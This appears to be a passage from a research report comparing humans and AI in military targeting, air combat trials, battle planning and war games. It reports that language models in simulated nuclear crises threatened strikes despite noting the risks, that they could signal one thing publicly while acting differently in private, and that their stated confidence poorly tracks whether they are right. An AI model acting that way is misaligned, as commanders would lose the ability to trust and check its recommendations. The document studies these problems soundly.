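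Tossell and colleagues' finding complicates the argument that commanders should weigh proportionality because judgement is a human strength. If a commander's view of an acceptable number of civilian deaths depends on the last recommendation they read, the software strongly influences the judgement even when a person makes it. The finding cannot be classed as automation bias, because there was no error to measure. The study also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

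### When pairs gain and when they lose

An experiment that compares people with and without machine advice can show that the machine helps people. To show that people also help the machine, researchers have to compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of their spread), with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

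In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had results from 420 papers. Pairs scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. Without the outlying experiments, that shortfall shrinks to 0.20. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers' own checks were small. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, compared with 451 that measured the gain over people alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person was needed.

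The averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, pairs scored 0.46 above both parties when the person was stronger, and 0.54 below the AI when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. In the newer analysis, pairs had no wide lead over people working alone when the person was stronger, so it offers less support for such gains.

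It is hard to improve on an accurate machine because overruling even a small share of its correct recommendations can add more mistakes than a person fixes. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 aircraft as friendly or enemy and gets 900 right. An officer who overrules half of the 100 wrong classifications corrects 50 mistakes. But if the officer also overrules 6% of the right ones, that adds 54 mistakes, and the pair does worse than the machine alone.

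Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *s* the chance that the officer overrules a wrong recommendation, and *r* the chance that the officer overrules a right one. For a choice between two answers, the officer and machine together are more accurate than the machine alone only if (1 − *a*)*s* > *ar*. As the machine improves, the officer must therefore become much more selective to add any accuracy. If the machine is 90% accurate, the officer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 99%, the officer must be more than 99 times as likely.

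This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but some mistakes in war are worse than others. A commander might accept a veto that lets several enemy aircraft escape if it saves one airliner. In that case, the pair could be less accurate than the machine alone and still be the better choice.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive a more general version of the condition and apply it to seven medical datasets. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw one from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The doctor-AI pairs did better than either the doctors or the AI alone in three datasets, and in all three the doctors were initially more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the pairs did worse than the AI. The table shows three of these cases and two examples from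 the 2024 analysis.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Diagnosing knee injuries from scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Finding spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Campagner and colleagues |
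| Diagnosing bowel lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | Campagner and colleagues |

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that doctors in the four failures lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice, which is algorithm aversion. Doctors who were wrong kept their answer against correct advice 66% of the time, compared with about a fifth of the time in the X-ray and bowel-lesion studies, where the pairs did well. The researchers themselves explain the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But doctors who were right kept their answer against wrong advice 86% of the time. More than half of the AI's errors still got through, mostly in cases that the doctors had also got wrong on their own.

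The doctors had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Skitka's students got the machine's instructions first, while busy with another task, and mostly followed them. Perhaps the order affects which mistake people make. If so, asking officers to record their own view before seeing the software's recommendation could reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. This is a guess based on separate experiments with different tasks, and testing it directly would be inexpensive.

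Pairs also seem to do better when they split a task than when both do all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts in advance, too few for a firm result. The 2026 analysis found better results with some division of labour, whether pairs were compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways. The finding fits the Tomahawk prototype, in which the computer searched and the person chose.

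The type of task also matters. In the 2024 analysis, pairs showed a performance loss when they chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and a gain when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19, though this could be chance). Approving or refusing a target is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a course of action is closer to open-ended work. The US Air Force's DASH trials have tested AI on this kind of planning with military staff. If the pattern carries over to military work, an officer adds more by helping to write a plan than by approving a target at the end.

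### Danger, fatigue, rank and consequences

No participant in these experiments believed that a missile was heading for them, as Patriot crews did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants were more reluctant to switch from sparing a target to striking it than from striking to sparing, so they probably took the task seriously. But they knew that nobody would die. The West Point cadets earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course points for completing the survey.

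The sessions were also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, and Skitka's students spent a little over an hour on the main task, with a break halfway. An officer may spend 12-hour shifts approving targets, night after night. If attention fades as Fitts and colleagues warned, the officer's last decisions of the night could be quite different from the first.

The experiments also mostly left out rank. The adviser in the West Point experiment was a team member with no authority over the participant, who could ignore the advice without explaining why. In a headquarters, a commander may be demanding more targets, and a junior officer who keeps rejecting recommendations may have to justify each refusal. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could also require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Staff would then approve bad targets even if they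 had no bias of their own, and a test of individuals would not detect the problem.

Wrong advice was much more common in some of these experiments than it would be from a system a military had chosen to use. The West Point adviser was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may therefore be less likely than a cadet in the experiment to catch a bad one. But fear of killing the wrong people could make the same officer check more carefully, and experiments on volunteers who don't have that fear can't measure which effect is stronger.

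## Military trials of AI against human pilots and planners

Armed forces have also compared AI with trained pilots and planners, sometimes in real aircraft. These trials are closer to war than experiments on students, but the forces and companies that run them publish much less about what happened.

### From a simulated dogfight to real fighters

In August 2020 an AI program flew a simulated F-16 against an experienced F-16 pilot and won all five dogfights. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, organised the contest and describes it in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The program came from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, and had already beaten programs from seven other companies. The pilot, call sign "Banger", had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's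 *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

The program received "perfect state information" (Aviation Today, 2020), so it always knew exactly what both aircraft were doing, an advantage no pilot has in combat. According to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020), the organisers could only partly reproduce this for Banger. Because the program did not have to sense its opponent, the contest mostly measured quick and precise control, which experts have listed as a strength of machines since 1951. DARPA's programme manager said that the AI had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment".

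DARPA hoped pilots would come to trust AI with the dogfight and concentrate on supervising several aircraft at once. AI has since flown real fighters. Most of the American flights used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School.

| Date | Aircraft | What the AI did | Opponent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | X-62A | Flew dogfights and long-range engagements | Simulated | 12 flights completed |
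| 2023 | X-62A | Flew dogfights | Crewed F-16s | 21 flights, winner undisclosed |
| May–June 2025 | Gripen E | Manoeuvred at long range, cued the pilot to fire | Crewed Gripen D | Three flights, no winner announced |
| Late 2025 | X-62A | Evaded a missile | Simulated missile | Maker called the response appropriate |
| Apr 2026 | X-62A | Intercepted using an infrared sensor | Crewed T-38 jet | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
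| July 2026 | Modified F-16 | Controlled the flight | None reported | Testing under way |

The 2023 dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI at any time, but never needed to during the dogfights.

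If 1,200 miles per hour was the two jets' closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over one second. The pilots in the 1951 report needed longer than that to start levelling an aircraft. A safety pilot could have stopped an AI that was flying strangely, but probably not one that made a sudden mistake at the closest point. For that second or so, safety depended on the software and on the tests engineers had run beforehand.

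AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force did not disclose who won. The school's chief test pilot told Kohler that dogfighting was only a problem to solve so that testing of AI in the air could begin. That is a sensible aim for a test programme, but the only published score against a human pilot in these trials is from the 2020 simulation.

### Long-range combat, missiles and infrared sensors

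The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter in 2025. They tested it in combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. On the third flight, Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human crew. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that a radar plane supplied both sides with targeting data. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, and in some runs they cut off the data from the command system to see whether Centaur could cope.

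Centaur flew the manoeuvres but only cued the pilot to fire, and the missiles were simulated. Firing therefore stayed at about level 4 or 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, while manoeuvring was much higher. The difference looks like a choice by the designers, because slides by Nilsson (2025), who heads Saab's advanced programmes, list target engagement among the actions Centaur can take.

The trial did not settle whether the AI or the human pilot did better, according to Business Standard. Saab's chief innovation officer, a test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a pilot would win and expected the pilots' chances to shrink fast. Saab has a commercial interest in that forecast, and Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reports that Saab owns 5% of Helsing. Helsing's claim about training speed is easier to accept. It estimated that the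 agent on the third flight had gained the equivalent of 50 years of a pilot's flying in a few hours of simulation.

Late in 2025, the X-62A practised evading a surface-to-air missile. Students at the Test Pilot School chose the scenario, and the AI trained on billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). In flight, the pilots used a tablet computer to hand control to the AI and stood by to take it back. When a simulated missile warning arrived, the aircraft evaded the missile without any input from the pilot, Defense One (2026) reported. Missile evasion is a strong candidate for automation because a pilot has little time to react. It also carries little legal risk because the manoeuvre doesn't kill anyone.

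The newest X-62A flights dealt with the main weakness of the 2020 contest, in which the AI got its opponent's position from a simulator. In April 2026 the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to find a crewed T-38 jet and fly into position to attack it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company doesn't give the number of failed attempts or say how a human pilot would have done with the same sensor.

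In June 2026 the Air Force and DARPA began flying an ordinary F-16 with an add-on kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. A month later they began tests in which an AI agent controlled the flight. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that pilots stay in the cockpit and monitor the AI. The aims include preparing AI for combat between several aircraft on each side. DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs in the confusion of war and whether people can trust it in those conditions (DARPA, 2026).

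The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions an earlier DARPA test in which a pilot who was convinced that an AI assistant was dangerous turned it off before it could help. This may have been algorithm aversion or good judgement, depending on what the assistant would have done.

Together, the flights give good evidence that AI can handle a fighter in fast manoeuvres and, more recently, that it can do so with real sensors. They give almost no evidence that it can decide whom to attack, because the testers had chosen the opponent before take-off and the AI never had to tell an enemy from an airliner. Identification remains a separate problem, as with the ship-defence system.

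### Choosing weapons in DASH 2

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each trial, programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Each of the 2025 trials covered one small part of the work. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

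DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. That may mean finding weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link to connect them. Six companies and a team of military programmers first watched battle managers do this by hand. They then built software that ranked the options and tested it with the battle managers in 45-minute simulations. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software.

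The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that AI software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The error rate was about the same as for people.

Officers gave very different figures for how much faster the software was. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to draft three plans, while software took about eight seconds to draft ten. The software was therefore 400 times faster per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, said the machines were 16 times faster. Ohlund's figure may include the time people spent choosing among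 the plans, but the published accounts don't explain the difference.

Claude also said that some of the plans would not have worked. In one example, the software proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. Claude blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better, but wanted a person to keep checking the plans "for the foreseeable future".

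Claude's account is compatible with the official claim about accuracy, since people make mistakes too, but the machine's mistakes may be of a different kind. Ohlund said that a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, so one flaw caused roughly two-thirds of that tool's bad recommendations. A programmer can remove all those errors at once by fixing the flaw. Until then, an officer who rejects one of the tool's plans may find the same mistake in the next.

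The software also proposed options that the battle managers would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that a task calling for sensors automatically brought a reconnaissance aircraft to mind, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' equipment. This is awkward for a system that relies on people to check its plans, because they may be least able to check the most useful suggestions.

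### Drafting whole plans in DASH 3

DASH 3, held in September 2025, required complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, routes, fuel and timing. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* describes problems ranging from planning an airstrike to investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled navy ship.

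*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

The 97% figure is for the best tool, while the 48% figure appears to cover all the human plans. The Air Force's account omits the tools' average score, the best human crew's score, the number of plans scored, and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point.

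Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, given them an hour, and pressed them to decide at once. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also worked without their usual classified networks and data.

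The software was also new to the scenario, and everyone received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of each weapon's likelihood of success. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the computer, as Ohlund put it, "does not forget". But the company behind the best tool had first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The tool's 97% was therefore partly due to preparation that people did without time pressure.

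These problems were unfamiliar more than uncertain, because the briefing supplied much of what a planner needed. That suits a machine with perfect recall, so the machine's higher scores need not contradict Cummings's framework, which gives uncertain problems to people. If half the briefing had been missing or wrong, the scores might have been closer.

Bad weather had exposed the error in DASH 2 but played only a small part in DASH 3. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan without them can still fail in cloud.

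Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that the Air Force intended them to become parts of a larger system that would not replace planners.

### Results from 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked different companies' tools for deciding what could be done about a target, choosing the weapons and drafting the full plan, with each tool passing its results to the next. Captain Adam Sochia says in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to do a task by hand a week earlier and was now fast enough to do five or six. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results. Neither account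 reports how many of the plans were valid.

Another DASH followed in July, with a crew under a Space Force officer and rules of engagement that changed during the simulation. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* again gives no scores for speed or validity. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These will be more like war but harder to score, since experienced judges may disagree about which plan is good. DASH 3 therefore remains the best published comparison of human and machine plans, despite its faults.

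### When checking becomes the bottleneck

The Air Force wants people to check what the software produces. Some invented figures, based loosely on DASH 3, show what that could involve.

The published 19 minutes could be the time a person needs for one plan or for a set of plans. If it is for one plan, a planner makes about three an hour, while a machine that takes a minute per plan makes sixty. An officer who spends two minutes checking each of the machine's plans can check thirty an hour, so the backlog grows by thirty every hour.

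If a plan takes *g* minutes to generate and *c* minutes to check, one machine and one officer can produce at most 60/*g* or 60/*c* checked plans an hour, whichever is smaller. If each check takes two minutes, the limit is 30 plans an hour, whether the machine generates each plan in a minute or, as in DASH 2, in less than a second. That is still nearly ten times what one person can draft. Raising the limit would require quicker checking or more officers, because a faster machine would only make the backlog of unchecked plans grow faster.

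Sochia's estimate fits this pattern. The software alone can be tens or hundreds of times faster than people, yet the team with the software got through only five or six times as much work. Other factors, including the team's extra week of practice, may explain part of this, and the estimate is one officer's impression.

When a commander needs only one plan, the officer could avoid the bottleneck by checking only the three that the software ranks highest, which takes six minutes. This works badly if all three share a flaw. It also gives up much of the advantage Ohlund sees in the software, that commanders could carry out several attacks at the same time. Each additional attack would add to the number of plans that need checking.

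An officer who rejects a good plan can usually take another, but one who overrules a correct yes-or-no answer, such as the identification of an aircraft, introduces a mistake. Caution in checking plans therefore does little harm when there are plenty to choose from, provided that the officer catches the bad ones.

It is less certain that people would catch the software's errors. At 97% validity, about one plan in 33 is bad, and an officer who has just approved 32 good ones may not look closely at the next. In DASH 3, more than half of people's own plans were not viable. Recognising a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one, but two minutes is not long to notice that cloud would block a weapon's sensor. The published results do not show how many of the software's errors the crews caught, or whether their changes improved its plans. Most of the laboratory studies also leave open whether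 the person improved on the machine.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggests giving AI narrow tasks so that people still have a rough sense of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This should make each check quicker and more reliable. The 2026 trials instead linked three functions, and an officer who sees only the final plan may miss a mistake in the first step.

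### Trials with the makers in the room

In DASH 2, company programmers often sat next to the battle managers and changed their software in response to comments. This is a good way to develop software, and the Air Force uses what it learns to decide what to buy. But it makes comparisons between software and people less reliable, because the programmers can adapt a tool to the scenario and fix it when the data is in the wrong format. The tools sometimes failed to recognise a message during DASH 2, and the company's staff may not be there to fix that at a headquarters under attack.

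The trials are unclassified because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months, and an open setting makes it easier for companies and allies to take part. As a result, neither the people nor the software worked with the data they would have in a war. This probably hurt the people's performance more, since they had learned their jobs on the real systems.

These problems cast little doubt on the machines' speed. Experienced planners with familiar data might need ten minutes instead of 19, but they would not need ten seconds. The gap in quality is much less certain. It could change with who took part, how much they knew about the problems and how well prepared the data was. A fairer test would give experienced planners problems from their own field and use a scenario that the programmers had never seen. The judges would not know who wrote each plan, and they would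 score the machine's plans both before and after an officer corrected them.

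## Metacognition and reasoning from context, tested in people and in AI

An officer who approves a machine's plan or has just identified a target looks again only if something seems wrong. Sharkey's table lists this ability to notice a possible error, called metacognition, among the human strengths. Psychologists test it by asking people how sure they are of an answer, and computer scientists now ask language models the same question.

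### What a confidence rating is worth

Suppose two officers each classify the same 80 vehicles as military or civilian, and each gets 64 right, or 80%. The first claims to be 95% sure every time and is therefore overconfident by 15 percentage points. The second claims to be 80% sure every time. The second officer is perfectly calibrated, because the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, but the ratings don't help identify which 16 answers are wrong.

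The third officer is 95% sure about 40 of the vehicles and gets 38 right, and is 65% sure about the other 40 and gets 26 right. This officer is also perfectly calibrated. A commander with time to re-examine 40 vehicles could choose the ones this officer was less sure about and would find 14 of the 16 mistakes. Using the second officer's ratings, the commander could do no better than choose at random, which would find about eight.

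Psychologists call this second quality sensitivity. One common score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the ratings carry no information, and 1 means they separate right from wrong perfectly. The second officer scores 0.5. The third scores (38 × 14 + ½ × (38 × 2 + 26 × 14)) / (64 × 16), or about 0.73.

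### Self-monitoring under stress

*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that most people are somewhat overconfident but can recognise their own errors. Stress seems to weaken their ability to recognise errors more than it increases their overconfidence.

In *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* (2015), Reyes, Silva and colleagues had 120 Chilean students give a filmed talk and do mental arithmetic in front of three unfriendly judges, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. A year later, 27 of the students did a visual task, nine each from those with high, medium and low cortisol responses. Two sets of striped patches flashed up for a fifth of a second each, and the students said which set contained a patch with stronger contrast and how sure they were.

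Students in all three groups were right about 83% of the time, and their average confidence was 84%, so a test of calibration alone would have found no effect of stress. But students in the group with the highest hormone response were worse at knowing which of their answers were wrong. Their sensitivity was 0.68, compared with 0.78 in the group with the lowest response. The groups were small, and Reyes and colleagues compared different people rather than the same people calm and stressed, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

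Later experiments give partial support. Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024), in *Hot metacognition*, tested the memory of 27 volunteers before and after they put a hand in ice water and did arithmetic while being criticized. Self-monitoring did not get worse overall, but it was poorer in volunteers who found the procedure more stressful. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* tested the hormone's effect separately by giving people cortisol as a drug, and their self-monitoring got worse regardless of how stressed they felt. Researchers cannot ethically frighten volunteers as much as combat does, so the effect in war could be larger.

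*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* tested military personnel in a task closer to combat. They made shoot/don't-shoot decisions, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. The threat made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but they told friend from foe as well as they did without it. Unclear images made them less accurate and more inclined to shoot, so they hit more enemies and more friends.

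### What haste does to doubt

Time pressure on its own appears to do less harm to self-monitoring. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, a time limit on a reasoning test lowered both scores and confidence, even when most people had enough time to finish comfortably. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* reports that confidence rose 46% when researchers reduced the pressure from high to low. In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, nurses in a simulated ward were about as well calibrated with a time limit as without one, although the limit made them more confident about easy cases and less confident about hard ones.

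Some apparent effects of haste may come from how researchers score the ratings. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, 32 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Those told to be fast took 650 milliseconds instead of 832, and their accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.2%. The instruction changed the usual measure of self-monitoring, but not a measure based on how evidence builds up over time.

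So people who hurry mostly seem to know that they are less reliable, but knowing this helps only if they can act on it. In Reyes's experiment, the students took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to choose an answer and another 1.2 to 1.4 seconds to rate their confidence, partly spent moving a pointer along a scale. A ship's officer with 20 seconds has time to feel doubtful for a second or so, but looking again, calling another ship or waiting for the object to change course takes longer.

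In the guidelines on human control of weapons, Sharkey argues that a hurried person may not feel any doubt, and describes four liabilities of automatic reasoning drawn from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. People reasoning automatically suppress doubt, because one answer comes to mind and they do not search for others. They invent causes and intentions that turn scraps of information into a story. They tend to believe and confirm suggestions, which is one source of automation bias. They also use only the evidence in view and ignore what is missing. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like a hostile fighter when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

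The experiments on time pressure do not fit the first of these claims very well, since people in a hurry often report less confidence, but they do not contradict the claim about missing evidence. An observer may be only 70% sure that the man with the rifle is a fighter, but that figure reflects how clearly the observer can see him, not the possibility of a wolf that the observer has not looked for.

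The human advantage in metacognition therefore depends on having enough time for doubt to arise and for someone to check it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a missile warning was false, had minutes, while the American crew in the Red Sea had only seconds. If a designer keeps a person in the loop for decisions that must be made in seconds because people can doubt themselves, that person will probably have no chance to use this ability.

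### Whether language models know when they are wrong

Researchers can get a confidence figure from a language model by reading the probability it assigned to its answer or by asking it to state a number. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reviews the mixed results. Large models are reasonably well calibrated on average, and for chat models the stated number can be better calibrated than the internal probability. However, across models from different companies and across prompts, stated confidence tends to be too high and poorly separates right answers from wrong ones. Recent work found that models' estimates of their own accuracy improve when they reason at length first.

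The paper reports that a model's rating of how hard a question is predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. This suggests that the ratings reflect how hard a question is for models in general more than gaps in a particular model's knowledge. A headquarters that ran two models and took the more confident answer would gain little, because neither rating would show which model was more likely to be right on that question.

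Training may change this. The same paper cites a 2025 experiment in which models given extra training predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own* (2026) studies models trained to predict whether they will answer correctly. These results suggest that ordinary training does not reliably produce the ability, but not that machines must lack it.

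Running the same question several times can also expose a model's uncertainty without asking the model about it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models scenarios written by experts on international relations and had them choose a course of action. It repeated every question five times, with the options in a random order. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and at least four agreed 67% of the time. An officer who ran the model once would see one recommendation with a short rationale and no sign that the next run might recommend something else. A staff can easily repeat a question to software that has no memory of its earlier answers, but can hardly do the same with a colleague. Agreement does not prove that an answer is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

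Even an accurate sense of uncertainty is useless if it does not affect what the model does. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its own abilities, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. GPT-5.2 accurately described its weakness at reading opponents but kept misreading them. Gemini 3 Flash noted that an opponent's habit of bluffing might hide a real attack, but still forecast restraint and lost to a nuclear strike.

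People do this too, as when the military volunteers fired more readily at unclear images. But a commander who reads a model's frank description of its own limits may assume that the recommendation below it reflects those limits, which it often did not in Payne's games.

### Images unlike the training data

A more basic difficulty is that a standard image classifier can give a high percentage to one of its categories even when the object belongs to none of them. It scores each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a classifier has categories only for tanks, lorries and buses, and its camera picks up a combine harvester. If the scores are 6 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus, the usual conversion raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Tank gets *e*⁶ / (*e*⁶ + *e*¹ + *e*⁰), or about 99%.

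That 99% means only that the harvester looks far more like a tank than like a lorry or a bus, not that the classifier has seen anything like it before. Engineers can add an "unknown" category or a separate check for unusual images, but they can tune either one only on examples they have thought of.

A calibration test on ordinary images can therefore overstate how reliable a classifier will be in the field. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of the test images it labels with 95% confidence. If a tenth of the images it gives that rating in the field show objects outside its categories, it gets all of those wrong, and its accuracy at that rating falls to 85.5%, while the screen still shows 95%. A person can also misidentify an unfamiliar vehicle, but can answer that it fits none of the categories.

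### From written rules to reading a situation

In 2016 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that machines could not obey the rule of distinction. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) pointed out that the law contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Soldiers therefore interpret the rule in the situation they are in, and Suchman saw no evidence that a machine could do this.

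Part of this argument is outdated because it assumed that designers must state the conditions for each action in advance and without ambiguity. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, which can take an order in plain English and discuss whether a man carrying ammunition for pay counts as a civilian.

Another part of Suchman's argument has held up better. Following the computer scientist David Parnas, Suchman distinguishes whether a program carries out its instructions correctly from whether it can detect that it is in the conditions those instructions were meant for. Simulated tests can show whether it does the first but can never guarantee the second.

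### War games with people and language models

War games test reasoning from context because players must use a briefing and incomplete information to make decisions against an opponent, and no answer is plainly correct. Researchers usually score a model's play by comparing its choices with people's or by asking experts whether it was believable.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers over five turns, covering about a day. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard with a naval escort. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic oil exports and staged video of the boarding. The attachés recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability as Russian,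 and they disagreed over how to respond to some of the moves.

Specialists on Russia found the AI too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat or overreacted to an insult, and it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment with no obvious aim. Its caution may have come from its prompt, which included a penalty for escalating and described Russia as a set of institutions, with no guidance on how Vladimir Putin takes risks. No human team played Russia in the same game, so it is unclear whether an expert would have been more convincing. The organisers list the model as ChatGPT 4.0, which was already old.

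*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of MBA students in four simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Players had three to six options for each choice, so random picking would have matched the students roughly 17% to 33% of the time. Once the crisis had developed, the models' choices therefore predicted the students' choices hardly better than chance.

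That does not make the models worse, since the students were not experts and nobody judged which choices were good. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' justifications were almost all about cooperation and stability, with little about how an opponent might exploit them.

The best comparison with real experts is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In it, 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence and academia played out a crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulated additional teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

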